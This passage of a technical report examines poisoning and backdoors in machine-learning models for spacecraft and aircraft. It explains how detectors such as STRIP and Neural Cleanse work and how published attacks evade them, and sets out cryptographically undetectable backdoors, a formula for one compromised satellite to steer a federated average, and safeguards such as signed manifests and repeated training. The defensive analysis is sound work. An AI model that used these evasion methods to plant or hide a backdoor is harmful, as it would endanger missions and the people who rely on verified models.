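Unlike aircraft, spacecraft are usually reachable only by radio after launch. Their sensors age and their surroundings change, so a model that worked at launch may need new weights years later. Where the model is retrained determines whether the original verification still provides any evidence about the training.

| Arrangement | Where the training takes place | Inside or outside the verified software |
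|---|---|---|
| Model loaded before launch | The developer's computers | Outside, but engineers can verify the finished model with the rest of the software |
| Model updated by radio | The ground, after launch | Outside, and each new model needs its own verification |
| Retraining on board | The spacecraft | The training program is inside; the new data and weights are outside |
| Federated learning | Several spacecraft | Each satellite's own training program is inside; the other satellites' contributions are outside |
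| Model shared with open-source flight software | Another organisation's computers | Outside, even if the mission has verified its copy of the flight software |

The flight software may treat a model as a data file, so operators can replace the model by radio without changing any code. Tests of the old weights are then no longer evidence about the new ones. An attacker who poisons the model on the ground does not need to break into the radio link, because the operator's own staff will send the file.

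NASA's space system protection standard, NASA-STD-1006, is mandatory for the agency's missions and mainly concerns the command link, which projects generally have to encrypt. Encryption can stop an outsider from uploading a model, but it doesn't stop an authorized update from containing a poisoned one. Thummala and colleagues add that companies now rent ground stations to remote users, which gives intruders more ways to reach the link.

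There is good evidence that attackers target ground systems. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2023; since extended to 2026) collects more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents from 1962 onwards and finds that attackers increasingly break into the ground segment. It treats attacks on machine learning as a future threat, separate from confirmed types of incident. The incidents show that intruders can get near the computers on which operators might retrain a model, but not that anyone has used such access to poison one.

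Radiation complicates the search for tampering after an update. A particle can flip a bit in the spacecraft's memory and change a weight, so an altered weight in orbit is not proof of an attack. The operator can compare the weights with the approved file, and thousands of coordinated changes would be hard to attribute to radiation. ECSS suggests that engineers flip bits deliberately to test how the model responds. It also lists voting between several units as a protection, but voting fails if the units all run the same poisoned model, because they will give the same wrong answer.

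If a spacecraft retrains its own model on board, the training program becomes flight software. Engineers then have to test it and control its configuration like other flight software, and they can control the learning rate the same way. The program and learning rate then get more scrutiny than they might on the ground. However, the weights come from data that did not exist when engineers verified the program.

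If a satellite's model learns from what it observes, an attacker may not need access to a computer to carry out a training-time attack. Repeatedly showing a pattern to the satellite's camera, or sending one to its receiver, could put that pattern into the training data. The same action against a frozen model would only be an input attack.

ECSS leaves on-board training out of its handbook because it considers such training unlikely in the near future, which need not contradict the longer-term forecast by Thummala and colleagues. ECSS does suggest checking the data's health on board, or sending samples to the ground for review. The value of a sample depends on its size. If a fraction p of the images is poisoned and the spacecraft sends n images chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

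1 − (1 − p)^n

If one image in every 200 is poisoned, a sample of 200 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. A sample of 600 raises the chance to 95% but takes three times as much radio capacity. The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned image, which may look normal.

**Federated learning.** In the simplest version, the satellites of a constellation send each other their weights and all adopt the average. Suppose there are K satellites, the honest ones all send a weight of w, and an attacker who controls the remaining satellite wants the average to be w\*. The attacker sends

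w + K(w\* − w)

If nine of ten satellites send an honest weight of 2 and the attacker wants an average of 2.5, the attacker sends 7 from the tenth, which brings the total to 25. One compromised satellite can therefore choose the result for all ten, even though the training program on the other nine works as verified.

Limiting how far any contribution may differ from the others would block this crude version of the attack, but not one that moved the average a little in every round. Thummala and colleagues expect a similar danger from data centres in orbit, where a spacecraft might store models too large for its own memory. An attacker could poison a model there before the spacecraft fetches it.

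Spacecraft used to run mostly custom software, so an attack on one was unlikely to work on another. Many missions now build on NASA's open-source core Flight System. Sharing code helps security because more engineers can inspect it, but Thummala and colleagues cite earlier work that found a weakness ransomware could exploit on any spacecraft using the framework without other protection.

They expect the risk to grow as NASA publishes trained models for the same framework, and they advise against taking open-source models for a spacecraft directly from the internet. Engineers cannot inspect a model's weights the way they can inspect the framework's code, and one poisoned model could reach every mission that downloads it.

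Commercial components pose a similar problem, because the buyer may not know that a component contains a learned model, let alone how the supplier trained it. NASA's handbook lists documents that a project should produce for an AI system, including a report on the origin and quality of its data and an analysis of security threats. The buyer could make the same documents a condition of the purchase contract, while the supplier still has a reason to provide them.

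## Whether tests on a finished model can reveal tampering

The buyer of a commercial component may receive only a finished model and some paperwork. If tests on that model could find all tampering, there would be little need for buyers to ask how the supplier trained it or for standards to protect training. Tests do find some kinds of tampering, and several look specifically for backdoors. But researchers who designed a backdoor to evade a particular test have usually succeeded, and for a few ways of building a backdoor, there is a mathematical proof that no practical test can detect it.

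### Ordinary test sets

Suppose a trigger appears by chance in a fraction p of the pictures a detector sees. A test set of n independent pictures misses it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If each picture has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, a test set of 10,000 independent pictures has a 99% chance of missing it entirely. With 55,000 pictures, half of the LARD set, that chance is still 95%. A developer would need about three million independent pictures for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

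If the attacker picks a trigger that never occurs by chance, p is practically zero and no random sample is large enough to find it. Even if a test image did contain the trigger, the resulting failure might not reveal the tampering. A detector that has to find the runway in 95% of images may fail on 500 out of 10,000, and an engineer would have to notice that one additional failure had a different cause.

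### Robustness tests and formal proofs

Robustness tests try out samples of noise, fog or blur on known pictures, while a local formal proof covers every altered picture within some limit. For a known picture x₀, a typical statement is:

for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel, the box moves by at most b

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the proof covers far more pictures than anyone could test, but it does not cover a white stripe on dark grass, which can change a pixel by 170. Raising ε to 170 does not help, because the range would then include pictures with no visible runway, and the statement would be false even for an untampered detector.

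An engineer could instead use proofs that allow any change inside a small patch and none elsewhere. In a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, a 10-by-10 patch can sit in 14,161 positions, so 55,000 pictures would need about 780 million proofs. The proofs would rule out triggers of that size in those pictures, but not in the pictures the camera takes on the next approach. Robustness tests and local proofs both start from inputs the developer has, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is not close to any of them.

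### STRIP

EASA suggests STRIP as a way to check a model for poisoning before service. Its inventors, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned a strength of common backdoors against the attacker. Such a trigger works on any picture, whatever else the picture shows, so it should still work when somebody lays a second picture over the first. The method has four steps:

1. Blend the suspect picture with N clean pictures chosen at random.
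2. Run the model on each blend.
3. Calculate the entropy of each answer and take the average.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

The entropy of one answer is

H = −Σ y_i · log₂(y_i)

where y_i is the probability that the model assigns to class i. With ten classes, H is 0 if the model is certain and 3.32 if it finds all ten equally likely. Blending usually makes the model unsure about a clean picture, but it stays certain about a picture with the trigger. The developer sets the threshold using clean pictures alone, for example so that 1% of them cause a false alarm.

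Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of image set and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it missed none of the triggered images in four combinations and 1.85% in the fifth. It also worked when the trigger covered the whole image and when one model had ten triggers.

All these results require a picture containing the trigger. Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for use in operation, when the attacker eventually supplies one. Before the model enters service, a developer can apply STRIP only to pictures already in hand, so its value depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned 250 training images and the developer still has them, STRIP could work well. In a set of 55,000 clean images and those 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 550 of the clean images and nearly all of the poisoned ones.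 A person could check these roughly 800 images in a little over two hours, at ten seconds each. If the attacker replaced the weights, or the backdoor came with a borrowed model, the developer has no picture with the trigger and STRIP finds nothing. EASA's suggestion does not distinguish these cases.

STRIP also assumes that the model sorts pictures into classes and that the trigger overrides the rest of the picture. A runway detector instead outputs a box around the runway. If a backdoor shifts that box 10 pixels sideways, its position still depends on where the runway is, so blending in other pictures would probably affect it much as it affects a correct box.

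Gao and colleagues, who developed STRIP, also found two ways around it. They trained a model whose trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 98.2% success, but seldom on ships or trucks, and they concede that STRIP is not effective against such triggers. For a runway detector, the equivalent would be a trigger that works only at night. They also trained a model on blends of triggered pictures, each given a random label, which made the entropy of clean and triggered pictures similar. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, but the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, which would alert a careful developer.

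*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed that flaw by training the tampered model to keep the original model's entropy pattern. The trigger still worked 95% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 97.4%, compared with 99.1% for a tampered model without the disguise. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports a smaller trial in which STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered pictures. EASA named STRIP as an example in March 2024, about four years after an attack that could evade it was published.

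### Reconstructing the trigger

Some methods search for the trigger inside the model and need no triggered picture. The best-known early one comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, published in 2019. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a classifier call every picture an aeroplane normally takes a large change to each picture, but if the model has a backdoor for that class, a small patch is enough. For each class t, the program looks for the change δ that minimises

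(error in assigning the changed pictures to t) + λ · (size of δ)

where λ controls how strongly the search favours small changes. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others, using an anomaly index:

index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose nine classes need changes of 90 to 110 pixels and the tenth needs only 20. If the median is 99 and the MAD is 4, the index is (99 − 20) / (1.4826 × 4), or about 13.

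The usual threshold is 2. If the sizes for a clean model follow a normal distribution, each class has about a 2% chance of falling that far below the median, so with ten classes roughly one clean model in five would exceed the threshold. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) is therefore too confident in stating that a model above the threshold is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor.

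A detector that detects only runways has one class, so the index has no other classes to compare it with. An engineer could still search for the smallest patch that moves the bounding box, but would need clean detectors of the same kind to judge whether that patch was suspiciously small.

Attackers have evaded the method by breaking its assumptions about the trigger:

- **Size and number.** Gao and colleagues note that large triggers can escape it, as can separate triggers for many classes. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one backdoored CIFAR-10 model had an index of 0.81, lower than the 1.32 of a clean model.
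- **Form.** The search looks for a fixed pattern of pixels. It therefore fails on triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image, as Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out.
- **Natural features.** The search can stop at the wrong answer. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed "trigger" for the aeroplane class that looks like an aeroplane.
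- **Timing.** The attacker can make the backdoor appear only after conversion. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the full-precision models passed whenever the method gave stable results. After conversion to less precise numbers, the index was above 2 in four combinations of model and image set.

The last kind of attack matters for aircraft because engineers often convert trained models this way. Searching only the trained model would examine the wrong file, and searching the converted model may not be enough either. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) tested Neural Cleanse against 36 versions of a similar attack. Only 7 gave a detection score above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

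The broadest experience comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran public contests from 2020 to 2024. The contests included object detectors, which are closer to a runway detector than the classifiers in most studies. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme settled on two detection methods, trigger reconstruction and analysing the weights for statistical anomalies. Many detection tools still worked on a new architecture or data set but were "extremely sensitive" to the learning rate, the number of epochs and the type of trigger. A success rate measured on one set of models may therefore not apply to a model trained with other settings. An attacker who can change the hyperparameters might choose values at which the developer's detection tool works badly.

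### ESA's competition on spacecraft telemetry

In a European Space Agency competition held from 29 May to 29 August 2025, 217 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers in 45 poisoned telemetry forecasting models meant for space operations. For each model, they submitted 225 numbers describing the trigger over 75 time steps on three channels.

The organisers gave the teams the clean telemetry, the clean forecaster and the 45 suspect models. After a month they published a baseline program adapted from Neural Cleanse. The teams knew how long the triggers were and that a poisoned model repeats its trigger in the forecast. They had also seen one example trigger, a sine wave. They did not know the shapes of the other triggers, the delay before the model responded or how the organisers had poisoned the models.

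The score for one trigger was the average over the 225 numbers of

min( |y − ŷ| / R, 1 )

where y is the true value, ŷ is the team's answer and R is the range of the true trigger, extended to include zero. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Fifteen triggers gave the teams feedback during the contest, and the other 30 decided the ranking.

| Submission | Average score | Running time for all 45 models |
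|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | none |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Popular public program | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Second place | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| First place | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

A submission of all zeros scored fairly well because most triggers left at least one channel untouched, and only half of the teams beat it. But the winning answers were close to the true triggers in nearly every case, and they reproduced a random oscillation that nobody could have guessed.

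The winner first tried 35 simple shapes, then improved the best one with small changes and gradient descent. A further step used the way these backdoors work. If f_p is the poisoned model, X is normal telemetry and δ is a guess at the trigger, the model's response to the guess is

G(δ) = f_p(X + δ) − f_p(X)

The true trigger T satisfies G(T) ≈ T, so using the response to one guess as the next guess can bring the guess closer to T. The calculation does not use the clean forecaster, which a model's buyer would probably not have.

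One of the 45 models was a control that the organisers had trained further on clean data. The top three teams all correctly answered that it had no trigger, although the second-placed team entered the zeros for that answer by hand after its program failed to settle on one.

Unlike a real auditor, the teams could assume that almost every model had a trigger, and they knew its length and effect. Feeding the response back in finds only a backdoor that copies its trigger, so it would miss one that moves a box sideways. Kotowski and colleagues add that the search methods would scale badly if the length or delay were unknown. They had expected some leading teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, but none of the leading solutions they describe did so.

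An operator who regularly retrains the same forecaster is better placed than most auditors to detect tampering. The operator can compare the new model with the previous one and knows the form of the input. The search is also practical, since the winning program needed only about 17 minutes per model.

### Spectral and curvature methods

Spectral methods look for a statistical trace of the poison. In a common version, the developer runs all the training images of one class through the model and records the values in one of its inner layers as a vector r_i for each image. The program finds the direction v in which these vectors vary most and gives each image the score

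s_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

where r̄ is the average vector. The developer removes the images with the highest scores and trains again. As Gao and colleagues point out about methods of this kind, the developer needs access to the poisoned examples.

The method assumes that the poisoned images form a separate group, far enough from the others to determine v. If they make up a fraction q of the images and their group lies a distance D from the rest, they add q(1 − q)D² to the variance along the line between the two groups. With 250 poisoned images out of 55,250, this is 0.0045·D². To add as much variance as the clean images have along that line, the poisoned group would have to lie about 15 of the clean images' standard deviations away.

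Curvature methods work on the finished model. They measure how sharply the model's error bends as the input changes, because a trigger can make the model unusually sensitive in one direction. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that an effective backdoor can leave almost no such trace. The proof uses kernel regression, a method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and serves as an exact model of very wide neural networks. Similarity falls with the distance r between two inputs:

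k = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. Suppose the attacker adds a tight group of poisoned examples, and a triggered input lies at distance r from them. If the poison changes the prediction by E, it adds a curvature of

C = (r² / ℓ⁴) · E²

With ℓ = 1 and E = 1, C is 0.01 at r = 0.1 and 0.0001 at r = 0.01. The backdoor works almost equally well at both distances, but the added curvature cannot be distinguished from the ordinary curvature of a clean model.

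The proof requires the poisoned examples to be nearly identical and to dominate the prediction near the trigger. It also requires the network to represent a triggered input as a near-copy of them. Granziol argues that real networks come close to this because training pulls examples with the same label together, and measurements on a CIFAR-10 network support the argument. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor started to work at a smaller share of poisoned data than was needed to make it visible. With more poisoned data, the analysis sometimes produced a recognisable picture of the trigger.

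The result therefore describes a range in which spectral and curvature methods fail, but it does not rule out other kinds of test. Linear models have no such range because the curvature does not vanish in them as r shrinks.

Granziol also tested a defence that does not rely on detection. It adds a penalty during training for the model's sensitivity to changes in its input. With 2% of the images poisoned, increasing the penalty tenfold cut the trigger's success rate from 82% to 7%, but accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Training for five times as long raised accuracy to 79% but also raised the trigger's success rate to 71%.

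### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use cryptography to construct backdoors that provably escape detection by every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

One way to build a backdoor uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and takes control of the output if the signature is valid. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ, even with access to all the weights. The proof assumes only that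 unforgeable signatures exist. This method does not hide the checker, so an engineer who examined the network's structure might notice an extra part with no obvious purpose.

Another construction also hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random-feature models, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding a secret pattern to any input then reverses the model's answer. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. The attacker follows the approved procedure on the approved data and tampers only with the source of randomness, so repeating the training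 does not expose the attack, just as it would not expose a hand-picked seed.

This also limits formal verification. An efficient program that proves models robust and never gives a false proof would have to reject every model with such a backdoor. If it accepted the honest models, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore also reject nearly all honest models of this type.

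Neither construction fits a runway detector well. Engineers train all the detector's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the random-feature backdoor could survive that. The signature backdoor needs precise control over the digits of the input. Light, distance and camera noise would probably spoil a signature printed on a sheet beside the runway, but somebody who could alter the digital image before it reached the detector would avoid this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues say error-correcting codes could make the signature less fragile.

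"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A developer who tried to adapt such a model to runway images would probably get suspicious when its error never fell.

More recent theory favours the defender when the attacker can only poison labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that the model has to learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

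Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as input. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the poisoned models recognised it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85 to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both the poisoned models and the defenders' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

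A developer can't learn from the theorem whether a model has a backdoor, and the theorem assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained usable examples by running a trigger reconstruction program on the poisoned model. This worked well for triggers made of up to eight text strings but usually failed with ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks by other routes, such as the model's weights, the randomness in training or images designed around a secret trigger.

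### Models with few inputs

Some flight models are small enough for much stronger tests. Suppose a model takes five sensor readings, each within known limits. Dividing each range into 50 steps gives 312.5 million combinations, which a computer that evaluates 10,000 per second would finish in under nine hours. A trigger could still lie between the steps. For a small network, though, formal verification may be able to cover all five ranges in full instead of small regions around known inputs.

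The cryptographic constructions also need large inputs. If each of the five sensors delivers 12 bits, the whole input has 60 bits, while a typical secure signature takes several hundred. The lattice problems likewise need many dimensions to be hard.

The developer still has to know the right answer for every combination. This is realistic for a surrogate model, which imitates a slower but trusted calculation. For example, if a learned model replaces a long computation of rotor loads, engineers can run the original computation at any point they want to test. EASA already allows the test data for some surrogate models to come entirely from the trusted calculation. An attacker would then have to tamper with that calculation as well.

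Few learned components are this simple. ESA's telemetry forecasters take 400 time steps on three channels, or 1,200 numbers, so the teams could not try every input and had to search for triggers. Even a small 128-by-128-pixel greyscale image has 256^16,384 possible versions, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no formula gives the correct runway position in each of them.

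## Protecting and recording the training process

Tests cannot practically cover every picture a runway detector may see, so a developer also has to protect the detector's training. The developer can record what goes into the model, limit who may change it, repeat the training as a check, and design the aircraft so that a tampered model does less harm. A regulator could ask for each of these controls under objectives in EASA's concept paper, though the paper rarely names them.

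| Control | What the developer records | Who checks it | Objective that could carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | The source of each image and label, and every later change | A reviewer outside the data team | DA-04, DM-07 |
| Signed manifest | Fingerprints of everything used in training | The training server, then quality assurance | LM-02, CM-01 |
| Two-person approval | Who proposed and who approved each change | The second person, then an auditor | CM-01, QA-01 |
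| Isolated machines | Installed software, logins and file transfers | System administrators | LM-03, IS-02 |
| Signed models and build steps | The files that enter and leave each step | Whoever receives the model | CM-01, IMP-04, RU-01 |
| Independent retraining | The weights from a second run | A separate team | LM-07 |
| Proof of training | A cryptographic certificate | The buyer or the regulator | LM-07, or a supplier's documentation |
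| Monitor and backup | Disagreements during flight | Safety engineers | SRM-02 |
| Dissimilar models | What each model learned from | Safety engineers | SA-01 |

The Aerospace Industries Association argued in 2024 that security measures for machine learning should increase with the risk, as assurance levels do for ordinary software. On that principle, a level D detector might need only good records, while a level C detector might also need a second training run.

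### Provenance records and signed data sets

A provenance record lists where each image came from, when it was downloaded or rendered, which script produced its label and who changed it afterwards. The supplier signs the data set, and the developer checks the signature to confirm that nothing has changed since. A reviewer then picks some images, traces each one to its source and regenerates its label.

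This exposes tampering on the way to the developer and later edits in the developer's storage, but it does not help against a supplier who signs poisoned images. A public map service may not sign its images, in which case the developer can only sign them on arrival. The record is still useful after an attack is discovered. If one of the five LARD image sources turned out to be poisoned, the developer could find every model trained on it and retrain those models without it.

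Storage costs almost nothing, since a kilobyte per image comes to 110 megabytes for the whole LARD set. Staff time costs more. A commercial supplier may refuse to name its subcontractors to a customer but might agree to name them to the regulator.

### A signed manifest for the runway detector

A manifest is a list of everything that goes into a training run, with a fingerprint of each item. A hash function H calculates the fingerprint from the item's contents. Changing one character gives a completely different result, and for a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint. The individual fingerprints then go into a combined one,

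M = H(h_1 ‖ h_2 ‖ … ‖ h_n)

where ‖ means writing one after the other. For the runway detector, the procedure could be:

1. The team finishes its experiments and chooses the inputs for the final run.
2. A program calculates the fingerprints and M.
3. The lead engineer and somebody from quality assurance compare the inputs with the training plan, and both sign M.
4. The training server recalculates the fingerprints and starts only if M matches and both signatures are valid.
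5. When training ends, the server adds the fingerprint of the finished weights and signs the completed manifest with its own key.
6. Quality assurance compares the weights that the team wants to freeze with that fingerprint.

Suppose somebody changes the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.6 after the two engineers have signed. The fingerprints below are invented, and shortened from the real length of 64 characters.

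| Input | Approved | Found by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario files and runway coordinates | 9a41 | 9a41 |
| 55,000 images with labels | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Training code | 03bd | 03bd |
| Libraries, drivers and add-ons | d2f8 | d2f8 |
| Hyperparameters | 40b2 | **e91d** |
| Random seed | 5e70 | 5e70 |
| Starting weights | b816 | b816 |
| Combined fingerprint M | 1fa9 | **c63b** |

The server does not start, and the table shows which file to open. A change from 0.001 to 0.0011 would cause an equally clear mismatch, although the training curve might look normal. If an attacker replaces the finished weights shortly before the freeze, the last step also detects the replacement, which the DO-178C checks would miss.

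The manifest covers the file that contains the learning rate, but not the number that the program uses. A malicious add-on could read 0.001 from the file and apply 0.6 in memory. If the add-on was already installed when the engineers signed, its fingerprint is on the approved list.

Fingerprint checks also miss poisoned images that were added before the data set was approved. If 250 of the approved images are poisoned, the fingerprint includes them and every later comparison matches. If an engineer removed them without a new approval, the server would not start training. The manifest shows that the data are the ones approved, but someone still has to check whether they are clean.

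The manifest could fall under CM-01 if EASA's suggested list of controlled items also included hyperparameters, seeds and starting weights. A changed library fingerprint would also show that a developer has moved an approved model to a newer version of the training software, in which case EASA expects the learning objectives to apply again.

Calculating the fingerprints takes little time, so the main objection is that training settings are valuable and suppliers may want to keep them secret. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that finding good settings for a language model with 7 billion parameters can take up to 20 days of computing. A supplier might therefore hand over only the fingerprints, but a customer could still work out a short value such as the learning rate by hashing 10,000 plausible values in under a second and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, the supplier has to add a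 long random number to each setting before hashing it, and reveal that number only to an auditor.

### Two-person approval and isolated machines

Two-person approval is meant to stop attacks by employees with valid passwords, which ordinary network security lets through. How well it works depends on what the second person can see. A reviewer can compare two learning rates in a few seconds but can't usefully check 55,000 images by scrolling through them. The approval tool should therefore show only what has changed since the last version, such as twelve edited labels. The control fails if both people are dishonest or the second one approves without looking.

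Teams can leave trial runs unsigned, as long as the final run starts from approved inputs and not from the weights of a trial. If every trial needed a signature, teams might object that tuning a model takes hundreds of runs and that signing each one would halt their work.

An isolated training machine has no internet connection and runs only approved software. The training program can read its inputs but not change them, and administrators log every file that enters or leaves. These measures keep out remote intruders and block automatic updates that might replace a library. Training a small detector may require only one such machine, though a developer who rents computers has to rely on the cloud provider for isolation.

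Isolation does not help against malicious software that administrators install. The add-on that Rahaman and colleagues built also stole training settings without opening a network connection, by hiding them in the finished weights, which have to leave the machine anyway. The researchers recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and data set they tried.

### Signed models and build steps

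Software companies already use open frameworks to protect the steps between source code and finished product. In one, in-toto, the project's owner signs a plan listing the steps and who may perform each. Whoever performs a step signs a list of its input and output files. If the conversion tool received a different model from the one that training produced, the lists for training and conversion would not match. Another framework, SLSA, grades how trustworthy such records are. Its higher levels require the build service to create the record, so that a developer cannot write it by hand.

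The same records could cover a runway detector's chain, from the labelling script to the inference model. They reveal a file swapped between two steps, but not harm done inside a step. Rahaman and colleagues point out that reproducible builds, in which different people compile the same source code and get the same file, have the same limit.

Similarly, a signature on a borrowed model proves only that the named publisher released that exact file, so it does not rule out a backdoor planted by the publisher. A customer could ask for signed records of the steps before release as part of the technical documentation that RU-01 mentions. These records contain hashes of the files, not the files themselves, so a supplier would reveal little more than the order of its work.

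### Why two training runs differ

Repeating a training run from its manifest usually doesn't produce the same weights. Computers round results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into many parts that it calculates at the same time, and the order in which it combines them can vary from run to run.

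Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish repeating a result on one machine from getting the same result on different hardware. The second is harder because different chips may round a multiplication followed by an addition once or twice, and some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different types of processor.

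Training magnifies these small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different models. The effect shrank quickly when the disturbances came later in training.

Engineers can eliminate variation between training runs for a small model on one type of machine. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained a network with 1.8 million weights to recognise heart rhythms, and repeated runs produced weights with identical fingerprints. The method calculates the starting weights and the order of the data from fixed formulas, so an attacker has no seed to choose. With ordinary random starting weights, the score for one rare rhythm varied by 20 percentage points across 20 seeds, while the overall score varied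 by 4.

Repeatability across different hardware adds more overhead. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compiles the overheads that several projects report and introduces a method that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors.

| Where the result stays identical | System | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same set-up | Megatron Core, language models | about 2% |
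| Different types of graphics processor | EasyScale, image networks | 236% |
| AMD and NVIDIA processors, with 4-bit numbers | CertiSum, language models | 12–61% for the larger inputs |
| NVIDIA, Apple and ordinary processors | OPEN-1B, a language model | 420–580% |

The figures are only a rough guide because the projects used different models and baselines. For a change of hardware, the 236% figure is the most relevant to a runway detector, which is also an image network. Repeatability on unchanged hardware is already practical at a much larger scale, since *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the whole training system of the language model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic.

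If training can be repeated only on one type of computer, archiving that computer along with the data may not be enough. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and an investigator may need to repeat the training long after the last computer of that type has failed.

### How close a rerun must be

For an independent rerun, a second team takes the inputs from the archive, builds the software itself and trains the model on its own machine. If the system is fully repeatable, the team only has to compare the fingerprints of the two trained models. A match rules out swapped weights, a learning rate changed in memory, a manipulated data order and an add-on present only on the first machine. It does not rule out poisoned images, a harmful seed or a backdoor in the starting weights, because the second run reuses them.

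Any mismatch needs an explanation, although the cause may be an updated driver. Fingerprints saved after every training step make the cause easier to find. A hundred passes through 55,000 images, in batches of 32, take about 172,000 steps, but engineers can find the first differing step in 18 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range. Donaghy and colleagues saved such fingerprints for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and saving them took about six seconds per step. A runway detector is far smaller and should need much less time.

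If the hardware differs and the system is not repeatable, even two untampered runs will produce different weights. Comparing the models' accuracy is a poor way to detect tampering, because a model with a backdoor scores almost the same as a clean one. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also found in *OpGuard* that overall measures such as the training loss are noisy and do little to explain why two runs diverged.

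Engineers can instead replay short stretches of training between saved versions of the weights, so that rounding differences have little time to grow. They first repeat some stretches without tampering to see how much the results normally differ. If the resulting weights are never more than 0.01 apart, they might accept a distance of up to 0.02.

Proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, uses replays of this kind as evidence that a training run took place. An attacker can exploit it in at least two ways. Shifting the weights by just under 0.02 in each of 1,000 stretches could move them by almost 20 in total, if later training does not undo the shifts. If the auditor replays only 10 of the 1,000 stretches, a single swap has a 99% chance of escaping detection. Donaghy and colleagues reject such schemes because a backdoor needs only a few poisoned examples, which a statistical check may miss.

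A runway detector is small enough that a team can replay its whole training run. If ordinary training takes one day, a rerun on identical hardware also takes about a day, while the OPEN-1B method would need five to seven days for each run. That method also depends on the company's proprietary library, so an auditor who uses the method has to trust the library.

Suppliers have good reason to resist this control, because the second team needs their data, code and settings. An auditor could do the work on the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement. LM-07 already calls for reproducible training, and EASA could state in its guidance when repeated training must produce identical weights.

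### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid the conflict over secrecy. The supplier publishes commitments, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the data and the model without revealing them, and then proves that the stated training procedure produces that model from that data. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof by three properties: an honest supplier can always produce a valid proof, a valid proof requires data that produce the model, and the buyer learns nothing beyond the commitments.

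The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of adapting a language model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, although checking a proof is quick. At that ratio, a one-day training run would need almost three years of proving, unless the supplier spread the work over many machines.

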